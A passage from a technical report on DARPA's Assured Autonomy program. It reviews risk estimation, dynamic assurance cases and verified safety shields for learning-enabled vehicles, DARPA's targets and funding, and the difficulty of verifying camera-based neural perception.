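The conditions may also be uncertain. With a 30% chance that the water is murky, the weighted average risk is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0037. The paper's general formula averages the barriers on the left and right of the diagram separately, which can understate the risk. If murky water also raised the emergency stop's failure rate to 0.8, the correct result would be 0.0127, but separate averages would give 0.0070. The problem didn't arise in the paper's tests, which assumed that the conditions were known.

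Engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each level of severity. When the estimated rate exceeds that maximum, the matching goal in the assurance case no longer holds, and the vehicle can respond by stopping or surfacing.

### Tests on a simulated car and underwater vehicle

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's estimates with the collisions in 608 runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The scenes varied in weather, and some had overly bright images or blurred or partly blocked cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, which corresponds to a 56% chance of at least one collision in a given minute, because the probability over t minutes at a rate of λ collisions a minute is 1 - e^(-λt).

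Actual collisions increased with the estimated rate. The two agreed fairly well up to an estimate of one collision a minute, but above that ReSonAte's estimates were too high. Overestimating is the safer error, though it could cause unnecessary stops.

The team also checked whether the changing estimate predicted collisions better than a constant rate of 0.829, a figure available only after the tests. The log-likelihood of the observed collisions was -709.8 with the changing estimate and -740.7 with the constant. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a "likelihood ratio", but it is the logarithm of one, so the evidence for ReSonAte is far stronger than a ratio of 30.9 would be. Over 608 runs, however, the changing estimate gave each observed result a probability only about 5% higher on average. ReSonAte's estimate is clearly better than a constant, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular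 run will end in a collision.

A car fit for the road would crash far less often than the one tested, and the tests don't show how accurate the estimates would be for rare accidents. Random scenes would seldom produce the failures needed to measure how well the barriers work. Hartsell and colleagues suggest a guided search to find more of these failures.

The risk calculation itself takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs need much more computing power.

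| Software running | Time per cycle | Graphics memory used |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network | 0.024 s | 47% |
| Driving network and monitors | 0.217 s | 87% |
| Driving network, monitors and ReSonAte | 0.218 s | 87% |

The monitors slow the software from about 40 cycles a second to fewer than five. The team also smoothed the estimates by averaging them over 20 cycles, which take more than four seconds at the slower speed. A sudden fault would therefore affect the smoothed estimate only gradually.

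The underwater test used a simulated BlueROV2 following a pipeline. The team counted an obstacle within 30 metres as a threat and one within 5 metres as the event to prevent. They estimated the failure rates from 350 simulations. In the one run they published, a thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% after 45 seconds. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the thrust.

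Both changes are in the expected direction, but a single run can't show whether the estimate of 0.25 was accurate. The team would need many runs with that estimate to check whether about a quarter of them end in a collision. Hartsell and colleagues were still working on this validation when they published.

### Revising the argument between missions

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applied dynamic assurance cases to self-adaptive software, but not to learned components. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) proposed them as a general framework for autonomous systems with machine learning. The framework includes a structured argument, a bow-tie model of the hazards, and assurance measures, such as the continually updated probability that a taxiing aircraft is close to the centreline.

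The assurance measure and the structured argument need updating at different times. An aircraft can act on the measure immediately, but *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* recommends revising the argument between missions, at well-defined points. The paper left using assurance measures in these updates to future work.

Three years later, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) showed in a set of slides, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, how operating data could change an argument. Engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The AdvoCATE tool colours the evidence green, orange or red depending on the data, then works out colours for the goals above it. A goal is green only if all the goals below it are green. Under a strict rule, one red goal below turns it red, while under a permissive rule this happens only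 if none of the other goals below is green.

The permissive rule can hide a serious failure. Suppose the argument for a taxiing aircraft requires both a limit on the network's errors and a working backup. If the backup fails, the top goal should turn red, but under the permissive rule it wouldn't as long as the goal about the network stayed green.

The slides also give a rule for updating the probabilities in a bow-tie diagram. Suppose engineers see 2 controller faults in 200 simulated missions and estimate that a fault occurs in 1% of missions. They expect one fault in the next 100 missions. If those missions produce one fault or none, they keep the estimate. If they produce four, the new estimate is (2 + 4)/(200 + 100), or 2%, and the engineers recalculate the probability of an accident. If the result exceeds the target level of safety, the aircraft has to stop operating. Otherwise, they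 can improve a barrier or accept the higher risk.

Denney and Pai developed this further in their NASA-funded 2024 paper. They were concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually give up safety margins because nothing bad happens. For example, to keep a runway free for other traffic, an operator might let an aircraft stray further from the centreline before it switches off its perception network.

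In the invented example, the switch-off worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. After the operator relaxes the rule, the switch-off fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The combined success rate is (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71%. The same four cases raise the estimated probability of invisible markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of a runway departure from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk grows by 49% but stays in the same category of the risk table, so the category alone would not show the increase.

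If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and breaks the safety target. The calculation can therefore show a loss of safety before any aircraft has left the runway.

Small samples can also cause false warnings. Denney and Pai's example allows no more than two failed switch-offs in ten operations. If the switch-off still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, three or more failures would have a 47% chance of occurring. An operator who received a warning almost half the time might start to ignore it.

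*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) also applies the approach to a fleet of NASA rovers that map their surroundings. In the initial assurance case, two checks are each expected to catch 99% of large position errors. Monitors on the rovers send data about these errors to the ground control software, where engineers can see whether the justifications in the case still hold.

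### Revel and the changing shield

Recalculating risk doesn't make further learning safe, because a network that learns by reinforcement on a real vehicle could make errors that cause crashes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) describes shields, which block unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. Revel, a tool from the University of Texas at Austin, updates the shield along with the network.

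Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combine a network f with a simple controller g, which serves as the shield. A proof shows that if the vehicle starts in a set of states φ and follows g, it stays in φ and never reaches an unsafe state. In each state s, Revel applies this rule:

if every possible next state under f(s) is in φ, use f(s); otherwise use g(s).

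A worst-case model of the vehicle and its surroundings determines which next states are possible. The proof depends only on g and φ, so each round of training can change f without making the vehicle unsafe.

However, a fixed shield may prevent the network from ever trying better behaviour. If φ includes only states in which the car is at least 50 metres behind the one ahead, the network can never practise following at 15 metres, even at low speeds where that would be safe.

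Revel therefore starts with a network that imitates the shield and trains that network under the shield's protection. It then builds a new shield that imitates the improved network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe. The shield is a list of linear rules, each for one region of states, and Revel can split a region in two to get a closer match. Each new shield has its own proof and φ, and Revel then repeats the cycle.

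The team tested Revel on ten simulated control problems against a fixed shield and two learning methods without a verified shield, DDPG and CPO. DDPG received a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and CPO was designed to keep such behaviour within a limit. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement in eight of the ten problems. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for four problems, and how long Revel spent on its network and its shield.

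| Problem | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Revel: network updates | Revel: shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 4.4 h |
| Noisy road (2D) | 107 | 0 | 16 min | 7.1 h |

Revel's proofs rule out violations as long as the worst-case model is correct. This safety usually didn't reduce performance much. Revel did about as well as DDPG or better on seven problems, and it beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise control problem, the car with the fixed shield braked earliest. Revel's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the cars trained with DDPG and CPO hit the car ahead.

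The proofs took a lot of computing time. Apart from cruise control and the pendulum, which had simple safety requirements, Revel spent 87% of its time on the shield. Verifying the networks directly would have been even harder. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools of the time couldn't verify any of these networks within half an hour.

Revel's main weakness is its worst-case model, which the team wrote by hand for each problem and kept fixed during training. If a real road is more slippery than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from the program, starts from the premise that learning safely within one accurate model isn't enough. Revel also needs equations that bound what can happen next, which engineers can write for a car's distance and speed but not for its next camera image.

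### Old evidence and new weights

In 2017, Aviation Week's *Darpa Wants Autonomous Systems To Stay Safe As They Learn* described the program's challenge as keeping systems safe while they learn throughout their lifetimes. But for the vehicle trials, Boeing trained the taxiing network offline and its collision-avoidance planner in advance, and HRL also trained the steering and lidar networks for the Army vehicle in advance. The defective networks that Cofer describes had also finished training before the tests. None of these accounts describes weights changing during a run, so the networks appear to have been frozen. It is less clear how Northrop Grumman handled the networks on its underwater vehicle.

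On the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Collins listed "safety-aware constraints on run-time adaptation" among its aims. However, its taxiing tests used badly trained networks that did not keep learning, so the tests provide evidence about guarding a fixed network but not about learning in operation.

New weights affect some kinds of evidence more than others.

| Evidence | After the weights change |
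|---|---|
| Proof about the network | Engineers must repeat it or show that it covers the new weights |
| Success rate in simulation | They must measure it again, including in conditions the old network handled well |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | It needs new calibration if the training images changed or if it uses the network's own features |
| Barrier failure rates in a bow-tie diagram | They must measure them again for barriers that use the network |
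| Proof about a backup controller | It still holds if the backup and its sensors don't depend on the network |

Denney and Pai's method adds new test results to old ones, which makes sense if the system has stayed the same but can mislead if it has changed. Suppose the 24 successes in 32 tests came from an old network, and a new one succeeds 6 times out of 10. The combined success rate is 71%, but the new network succeeded in only 60% of its runs, and ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate well.

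A network that changes often may never build up enough evidence. By the rule of three, showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the weights change every 100 runs, no version will reach 3,000.

Anderson and colleagues suggest incremental verification to reduce the work of repeating proofs. One way is to use the safety margin left by an old proof. The output of the small network from the earlier proof, ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) with x between -1 and 1, never exceeds 1, so a limit of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5. If engineers can show that retraining changes the output by at most δ for any of these inputs, the new output can't exceed 1 + δ. They don't have to repeat the old proof if δ is below 0.5.

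For example, if retraining changes the first term to 1.2 × ReLU(x), the output changes by at most 0.2 and the property still holds. If the factor becomes 1.6, the change can reach 0.6 and the old proof is no longer enough. The property is in fact false, because x = 1 gives an output of 1.6.

This shortcut is harder to use for a moving vehicle. A small change in steering at every step can take the vehicle into states the old analysis never covered. The shortcut also requires an old proof to build on, and none existed for the taxiing network's camera images.

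*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) addresses the wider problem of keeping an assurance case up to date. It proposes a single workflow for assurance at design time, in operation and after the system changes, with traceable links between the parts. These links could show engineers which evidence an update affects, but the engineers would still have to produce new evidence about the network.

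Aviation is taking a more restrictive approach. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE excludes models that adapt in service, so engineers would train a new version away from the aircraft, assess it and install it as a controlled update.

Vanderbilt's toolchain could help with controlled updates, because its records identify the tests and claims that depend on the old network. Controlled updates would also let engineers check a new version for a decline like the one that followed TaxiNet's extra training before they install it. But a vehicle that met a new hazard couldn't learn from it until engineers had approved the next version.

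## Official reports and outside assessments of the program

In August 2017, Neema showed prospective bidders a table of DARPA's targets for the program. One target was for software to eventually re-evaluate assurance cases with 1,000 items of conditional evidence. DARPA described the program's results in 2020 and 2022, but neither account includes measured values to compare with the targets.

### The targets of 2017

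| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that engineers can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1 to 2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2 to 4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4 to 6 of high complexity |
| Monitoring overhead | None stated | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | None stated | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
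| Physical trials needed | 10,000 to 100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

Neema labeled the table as an illustration and told bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods. Bidders also had to choose an example problem and state what they would achieve on it by the end of each phase. It would be fairer to judge a team by those commitments than by the table, but DARPA's accounts of the results don't include them.

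A dimension here is one of the quantities that describe the system's state, such as position, speed or heading. Suppose engineers distinguish only a high and a low value of each quantity, and a computer checks a billion combinations a second. Checking every combination would take a thousandth of a second for 20 dimensions, 18 minutes for 40, and about 40 trillion years for 100. A faster computer wouldn't help much, so engineers would need methods that handle whole sets of states at once, as Vanderbilt's star sets do.

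The table does not make clear how to count dimensions when a network processes images. Vanderbilt's VGG16 proof covered images of 150,528 numbers each, but only one quantity could vary. The proof was either 1,500 times the final target, if every number counts as a dimension, or below the starting point, if only the varying quantity counts. Neema also wanted bidders to explain how much accuracy their models would lose in order to cover larger systems.

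Monitoring overhead is the extra computing load that monitors add, as a share of the normal load. If the driving software needs 40 milliseconds per cycle, a 10% overhead leaves 4 milliseconds for the monitors. Some of Vanderbilt's published results are relevant to this target. In car tests of ReSonAte, its method for recalculating risk, the monitors and the risk calculation raised the time per cycle from 24 to 218 milliseconds, an overhead of about 800%. Vanderbilt's one-class detector of unfamiliar images took only 2 milliseconds per image. That would be about 8% of the driving network's 24 milliseconds, though the two figures come from different experiments. Both were research prototypes, so neither figure shows what a carefully optimised system would need.

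An item of conditional evidence might be a proof about braking that holds only on a dry road. The number of such items shows how large an argument the software can handle, not how safe the vehicle is. Suppose each item has one condition, which holds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. With 10 items, all the conditions would hold at once 99% of the time; with 100 items, 90%; and with 1,000 items, only 37%. A vehicle that stopped whenever any condition failed would hardly be usable, so the assurance case would have to identify which failures matter at that moment.

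The last target would reduce the number of physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. Ten trials without a failure are much weaker evidence of safety than 10,000, so proofs, simulations and monitors would have to provide the rest. But the table doesn't include the level of safety that all this evidence must establish together, so a team could meet the target simply by testing less.

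### Funding and plans

DARPA's budget requests to Congress show the program's funding in its early years. Each US fiscal year begins the previous October, so fiscal 2020 started in October 2019.

| Fiscal year | Request of February 2018 | Request of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $14.70 million | $15.70 million |
| 2019 | $18.02 million (requested) | $17.52 million |
| 2020 | Not listed | $25.55 million (requested) |

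The later figures add up to $58.8 million. This isn't the cost of the whole program, because the work continued into 2022 and the 2020 amount was only a request.

In the 2018 request, DARPA described Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of Explainable Artificial Intelligence, its program on learned systems that give reasons for their conclusions. The goal was to guarantee safety in "uncertain environments", where Neema's slides had used the phrase "adversarial environments". The new wording describes an easier task, because an adversary would look for a network's weaknesses, which rain may expose only by chance.

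DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists only plans for Assured Autonomy under a heading that covers both accomplishments and planned work. The plans include monitors for distribution shift and methods for verifying larger systems. For performance measures, the document refers to its lists of accomplishments and plans, but the Assured Autonomy list has no numerical targets. In almost the same words, DARPA attributed a 23% increase in one budget request and a 46% increase in the next to accelerating development and to tests of the technologies on several platforms.

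Some plans moved back a year between the two requests. In 2018, DARPA expected to apply the technologies to several vehicles in fiscal 2019 and to assess how much the results depended on modelling assumptions. In 2019, it listed both tasks for fiscal 2020. The teams weren't necessarily late, because the first phase on Neema's original schedule ended in October 2019, which was in fiscal 2020.

### DARPA's accounts of the results

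After the first phase, DARPA reported "early signs of progress". Neema mentioned several successes and singled out three, one each in the air, on land and underwater. The report has no example of a method that a team abandoned or a vehicle that failed a test. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army centre, which led the evaluation, were also part of the program.

An agency reporting on its own program also has to justify its budget, so it is likely to select successes. The report is still good evidence that particular events took place, such as a taxiing aircraft stopping when its camera image was degraded, but it is poor evidence of how often the aircraft would stop when it should.

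Neema said that "important work" remained before the technologies would be ready for real-world deployment. Such reservations are more credible because they go against the agency's interest in looking successful. The second phase was to make the methods work on larger systems, cover more hazards, cope better with changing surroundings and improve the vehicles' responses to problems.

Six months later, DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, was blunter about AI in general. Breaking Defense (2020) quoted him as unwilling to trust an autonomous system with his life "without having humans involved". He also thought that engineers lacked agreed methods for building AI systems, saying that "there is no discipline of AI systems yet".

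DARPA described the program's limits most candidly in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), its call for proposals for a successor program. It credited Assured Autonomy with producing verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases, but said two problems remained. Engineers could find a network's defects faster but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. Vehicles also switched to their backups so often that it interfered with their missions.

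Both criticisms fit the published experiments. Extra training on images from around the runway intersection made a TaxiNet network worse. Uncertainty about the position and the model left the backup in control of Vanderbilt's simulated racing car nearly all the time.

DARPA has a different incentive in a call for proposals, because a new program needs an unsolved problem. This could lead it to emphasise the old program's shortcomings, yet some of its praise for that program goes further than the evidence. DARPA wrote that the verification tools "can comprehensively explore" a system's behaviour, but simulation searches can miss failures. It also wrote that the runtime architecture "ensures operational safety", although Vanderbilt's racing car still had collisions even with a backup in place.

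These accounts give no figures, so they don't show whether the teams reached the 2017 targets. Contractors may have given DARPA measurements that it left out of its public summaries. The contractors' final technical reports would be the natural place to look for these measurements, especially the team-specific ones that Neema requested.

### Test officials and outside reviewers

The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, approves test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress on how the weapons perform. Its judgment of Assured Autonomy would carry more weight than DARPA's own, but its May 2022 notice only names the project lead and restates the program's aims.

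Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist, spoke alongside Neema at ARLIS's panel in January 2021. His slides listed a shortage of test methods, tools, test ranges and experienced staff for autonomous systems in general, and described current certification methods as mostly manual and subjective. The office was already receiving test plans for partly autonomous components and was working on interim guidelines.

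Zacharias also pointed out that safety monitors need tests of their own. This matters for the program's approach because a monitor can reduce the need to test a network only if engineers have good evidence that the monitor works.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, looked at where such methods fit in an engineering project. They work at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth and the Army Research Laboratory, neither of which is on Neema's map of the teams. They used a lifecycle from MITRE, a non-profit that does engineering work for the US government. It follows the V-model, in which engineers work down from requirements to individual components, then back up through integration to tests of the whole system.

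The table shows where they placed the main groups of methods and adds an example of each from Assured Autonomy.

| Part of the lifecycle | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Safer training, uncertainty estimates, formal methods | Revel's proofs for its safety shield |
| Acquisition | Standards, software testing, automatic test generation, performance measures | VerifAI's searches for TaxiNet failures |
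| Sustainment | Runtime monitoring, resilience to faults | Boeing's monitors in a flight simulator |

Ellis and colleagues credit the program with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring. They cite a paper on verifying ReLU networks more efficiently for the first, and one on Boeing's work in a flight simulator for the second. They didn't run either system, so their praise is based on what the developers had reported. This is common in surveys, so a favourable mention in one adds little to the original paper.

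Their main criticism is that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how the methods fit into the wider engineering process. For example, a manufacturer can produce a proof about a network during development because it has the network's weights. Government testers who receive the finished vehicle may be able to observe only its inputs and outputs, so they can't repeat the proof unless the contract requires the manufacturer to supply the weights.

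Ellis and colleagues also note that there is no framework for comparing how thorough and effective the new methods are. They conclude that acquisition and sustainment need more research, because those parts of their paper have fewer references. The number of references is weak evidence, since it also depends on which papers they chose to include. They call the mapping preliminary and leave a case study on an actual system to future work.

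The annual verification competition comes closer to an outside test, because all the tools have to solve the same problems. But the 2026 result for Vanderbilt's NNV covers a later version of one tool and doesn't show how well the program's proofs, monitors and assurance cases work together on a vehicle.

### What remains on the tools portal

On its program page, DARPA promised publicly available tools. The page directs readers to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which is still online. The portal offers "design studios", online workspaces where developers can train networks, generate test cases, run formal verification and build assurance cases. Researchers can also connect their own verification tools.

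The portal's list of tools includes Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain, Berkeley's VerifAI and a theorem prover for hybrid systems. It also includes a language for generating monitors that run within strict time limits, and the Control Systems Analysis Framework, which helps engineers evaluate and verify conventional and learned controllers.

According to a description from August 2021, each studio comes with documentation, a video demonstration and examples, and the portal lists the teams' publications. Visitors can download the program brief from the 2017 proposers' day from the same page. They can also use the site to create the account they need for the ALC toolchain. The Collins page has videos of the taxiing tests with a defective network.

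Outsiders could use the portal to check some of the 2017 targets. Someone with the ALC toolchain could run the simulated underwater vehicle with and without its monitors and measure the overhead they add, if the older software this requires still works. Checking the reduction in physical trials would be much harder because it would require a real vehicle and an agreed level of safety.

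## Why neural perception remained unverified

None of the program's published results proves that a camera or sonar network interprets its surroundings correctly. The teams proved properties of collision-avoidance networks that take a handful of numerical inputs, and of the image classifier VGG16 when photographs are changed very slightly. For TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway, they relied on simulations, monitors and a backup.

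### A requirement nobody can write down

An engineer can write a one-line requirement that a taxiing controller steer left if the aircraft is 2 to 8 metres right of the centreline and heading straight. The requirement involves two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, so a verification tool can check it for every value in the range.

A similar requirement for the camera network might be that for every image taken 3 metres right of the centreline, the estimate is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. This gives a precise range for the estimate but doesn't precisely define the set of images. According to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, engineers would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Even the smallest taxiing networks, which use grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, have about 10^308 possible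 inputs. A verification tool needs a formula that separates the runway images from the rest before it can start a proof. Engineers could train a second network to recognise runways, but then they would have to verify that one too.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the same problem for a braking car. An image of a car 5 metres ahead depends on what that car looks like, the weather and everything else on the road. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about newer models, noting that requirements such as avoiding collisions refer to objects and their movements, not to pixels.

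A closed-loop proof also needs an exact model of the camera, because each steering command changes the next image. Engineers can use the camera's geometry to calculate the image of a few painted lines on flat ground. Cai and colleagues note that such models don't work for complex scenes, which might include shadows, puddles and tyre marks.

Network size is a separate obstacle. One way to verify a controller is to divide the range of each input into 128 intervals and check every combination. A controller that takes only position and heading has 16,384 combinations, but one that takes a small image of 128 pixels has about 10^270. Newer tools don't need such a grid and can handle much larger networks, but they mostly verify behavior on small sets of images.

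Finally, the images may change after training. Even a perfect description of the runway in summer wouldn't cover the first snow.

### Robust but wrong

Most proofs about image networks avoid the missing definition by starting from a single image x. If f is the network's position estimate, a robustness proof might show that

|f(x') - f(x)| ≤ 0.1 metres

for every image x' close to x. The safety requirement is about the true position p:

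|f(x') - p| ≤ 0.5 metres.

If the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and the network's estimate is zero, the estimate may be perfectly robust and still be wrong by 3 metres. Measuring p would establish the correct answer only for images almost identical to x, as with the labelled photographs in the verification competition.

From 2021 on, researchers tried several ways to replace the missing definition with something they could analyse. The table lists four that they applied to taxiing.

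| Replacement | What the proof covers | What comes from data or checks in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Table of error rates | Probability of an unsafe state in a simplified model | The error rates |
| Assumption about the estimates | Safety of the modelled aircraft while the assumption holds | Whether the assumption holds |
| Network that generates images | Safety for every image it can generate | Whether these include what the camera will see |
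| Set of possible positions | A limit on risk if perception is perfect | How often the set contains the true position |

### A table of errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the camera and the TaxiNet neural network as a single unit that turns a true position into an estimate, which is sometimes wrong. They divided the taxiway into five bands and headings into straight, left and right. Then they counted the network's estimates on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing.

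| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities for such models, combines the error rates with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft. For example, when an aircraft is in the central band and heading straight, the published rates give the controller a 61% chance of going straight, including cases where errors in position and heading cancel out, and a 27% chance of wrongly turning right. If it turns right, there is a 3.7% chance that new errors make it turn right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit on heading. The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which takes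 less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

The method works for a network of any size, because the table depends only on the number of possible answers. But it assumes that the 11,108 images are independent samples of what the aircraft will see. It also assumes that conditions don't change, so error rates measured on dry afternoons may be useless in rain.

The model also treats each error as independent of the one before. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so the chance of two wrong turns in a row may be higher than 1%.

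The model also treats it as impossible for the network to mistake a left heading for a right one, because the table shows no such errors in 2,101 images. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but ignored errors they hadn't observed. That calculation got no further than four steps in two hours.

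They then added a guard that rejects an image when the network's activity matches patterns that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those images the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of consecutive failures. If the limit is ten and the images are independent, the chance of giving up at any one step is about 1 in 30 million. Ten images of the same confusing piece of taxiway aren't independent, so the real chance could be much higher.

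### Working backwards from safety

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong instead of using error rates in their proof. They worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead there. Ruling out only those sequences gives the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network that still keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

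One version of the assumption compares estimates with true positions, which gives engineers a requirement for the network. Suppose the taxiway has three bands and the aircraft is in the right one, heading right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left: right band heading right, right band heading straight, and central band heading right. The project's industrial partner has used such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

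This solves half of the specification problem, because engineers now know which network outputs are acceptable in each position but not which images the camera can produce there. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the camera and network together satisfy the assumption.

They therefore turned a second version into a runtime monitor that uses only the estimates, since the aircraft has no access to its true position. The monitor is small enough to run on board, with 7 states for three bands and 301 for 101 bands. The larger one took only 82 seconds to compute.

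The guarantee depends heavily on the aircraft model, in which the aircraft always moves exactly as commanded. The monitor can therefore calculate the aircraft's position from its starting point and steering commands. A network that always output "central band, heading straight", regardless of the camera image, would keep satisfying the assumption because the modelled aircraft would keep rolling straight ahead. A real aircraft in a crosswind could drift off the taxiway without triggering the monitor.

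The monitor could also stop the aircraft often. With three bands and one published set of error rates, it has a nearly 8% chance of intervening in the first two steps. Over long runs, the chance that it intervenes at some point approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

### A network that draws runways

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network is trained to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. Here, the first network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how the painted dashes appear. It generates an 8-by-16-pixel image that goes straight into the taxiing network.

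Together, the two networks take four numbers as input and estimate the aircraft's position and heading, which determine the steering angle. Tools for controllers with few inputs can therefore analyse them. The requirement then applies to every image the generator can produce. For starting positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the computed set of possible positions shrank to a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for some positions near the runway edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

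Some unrealistic images from the generator make the proof harder but don't invalidate it. It is dangerous, however, for the generator to leave out images that the real camera would take. To look for such gaps, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest one the generator could produce. But all 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so this check can't detect images that are also missing from the training set.

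Cai and colleagues made the analysis more precise by combining several rounds of perception, steering and motion into one large network. The earlier method produced a final set of possible positions that was 175% larger. They also analysed an emergency braking system based on the one in Vanderbilt's rain tests, but left 38% of the starting conditions undecided.

In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* settled all the remaining cases for grey images. The table covers 10,000 small ranges of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second).

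| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe cases result from the car's limited braking rather than from the network. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from the highest speed. In about 32% of the starting conditions, no controller could prevent a collision.

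For the colour images, the researchers replaced the GAN with a "world model", a generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. Engineers can therefore say which conditions a proof covers, whereas a GAN's extra inputs have no clear meaning. The world model also reproduced new simulated images more faithfully than a GAN with 130 times as many parameters.

The most important recent result on the problem proves closed-loop safety for a network that reads distances from images, over a wide range of starting conditions. But the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the greyscale version took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. A more accurate network was also harder to verify. In about ten hours, the method could verify 120 cases with a small distance network that had an average error of 38 centimetres, but only 10 cases with a larger one that had an average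 error of 17 centimetres.

The researchers have not yet shown that the generator's output matches that of a real camera. They trained and tested it on simulated images and acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Acting on several possible positions

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the network will make mistakes and has it give a set of possible positions instead of one. Conformal prediction, the statistical approach behind Vanderbilt's detectors, makes the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A shield then allows an action only if it is safe enough for every position in the set.

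If the set contains "right of the centreline, heading straight" and "right of the centreline, heading right", turning left is safe in both cases, so the shield allows it. If the set instead contains "far left, heading left" and "far right, heading right", the first requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield allows no action and the vehicle is stuck.

The team trained the network on pictures from a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. They then used a table of error rates, much like the one for TaxiNet, to calculate the robot's chances of leaving the taxiway and of completing its run. A shield that used the sets generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway than one that relied on a single estimate. At 95% coverage, the robot could also complete its run more often. At 99% and above, the sets became so large that the robot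 was very likely to get stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk for a whole run, but only for a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield allows actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 - (1 - λ)^n.

With λ at 0.1, the strictest setting in the experiments, the limit after 30 steps is 96%, which is hardly reassuring.

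The team left a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. The 99% coverage applies to single images from the same source as the calibration images, but the shield changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images it captures. The team suggests collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating, and repeating. Even if that worked, the chance that 30 independent images would all be covered is only 74%, given 99% coverage for each.

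### One failure and four kinds of evidence

Berkeley's simulations found the runway intersection where TaxiNet lost the centreline, but a robustness proof could have missed it.

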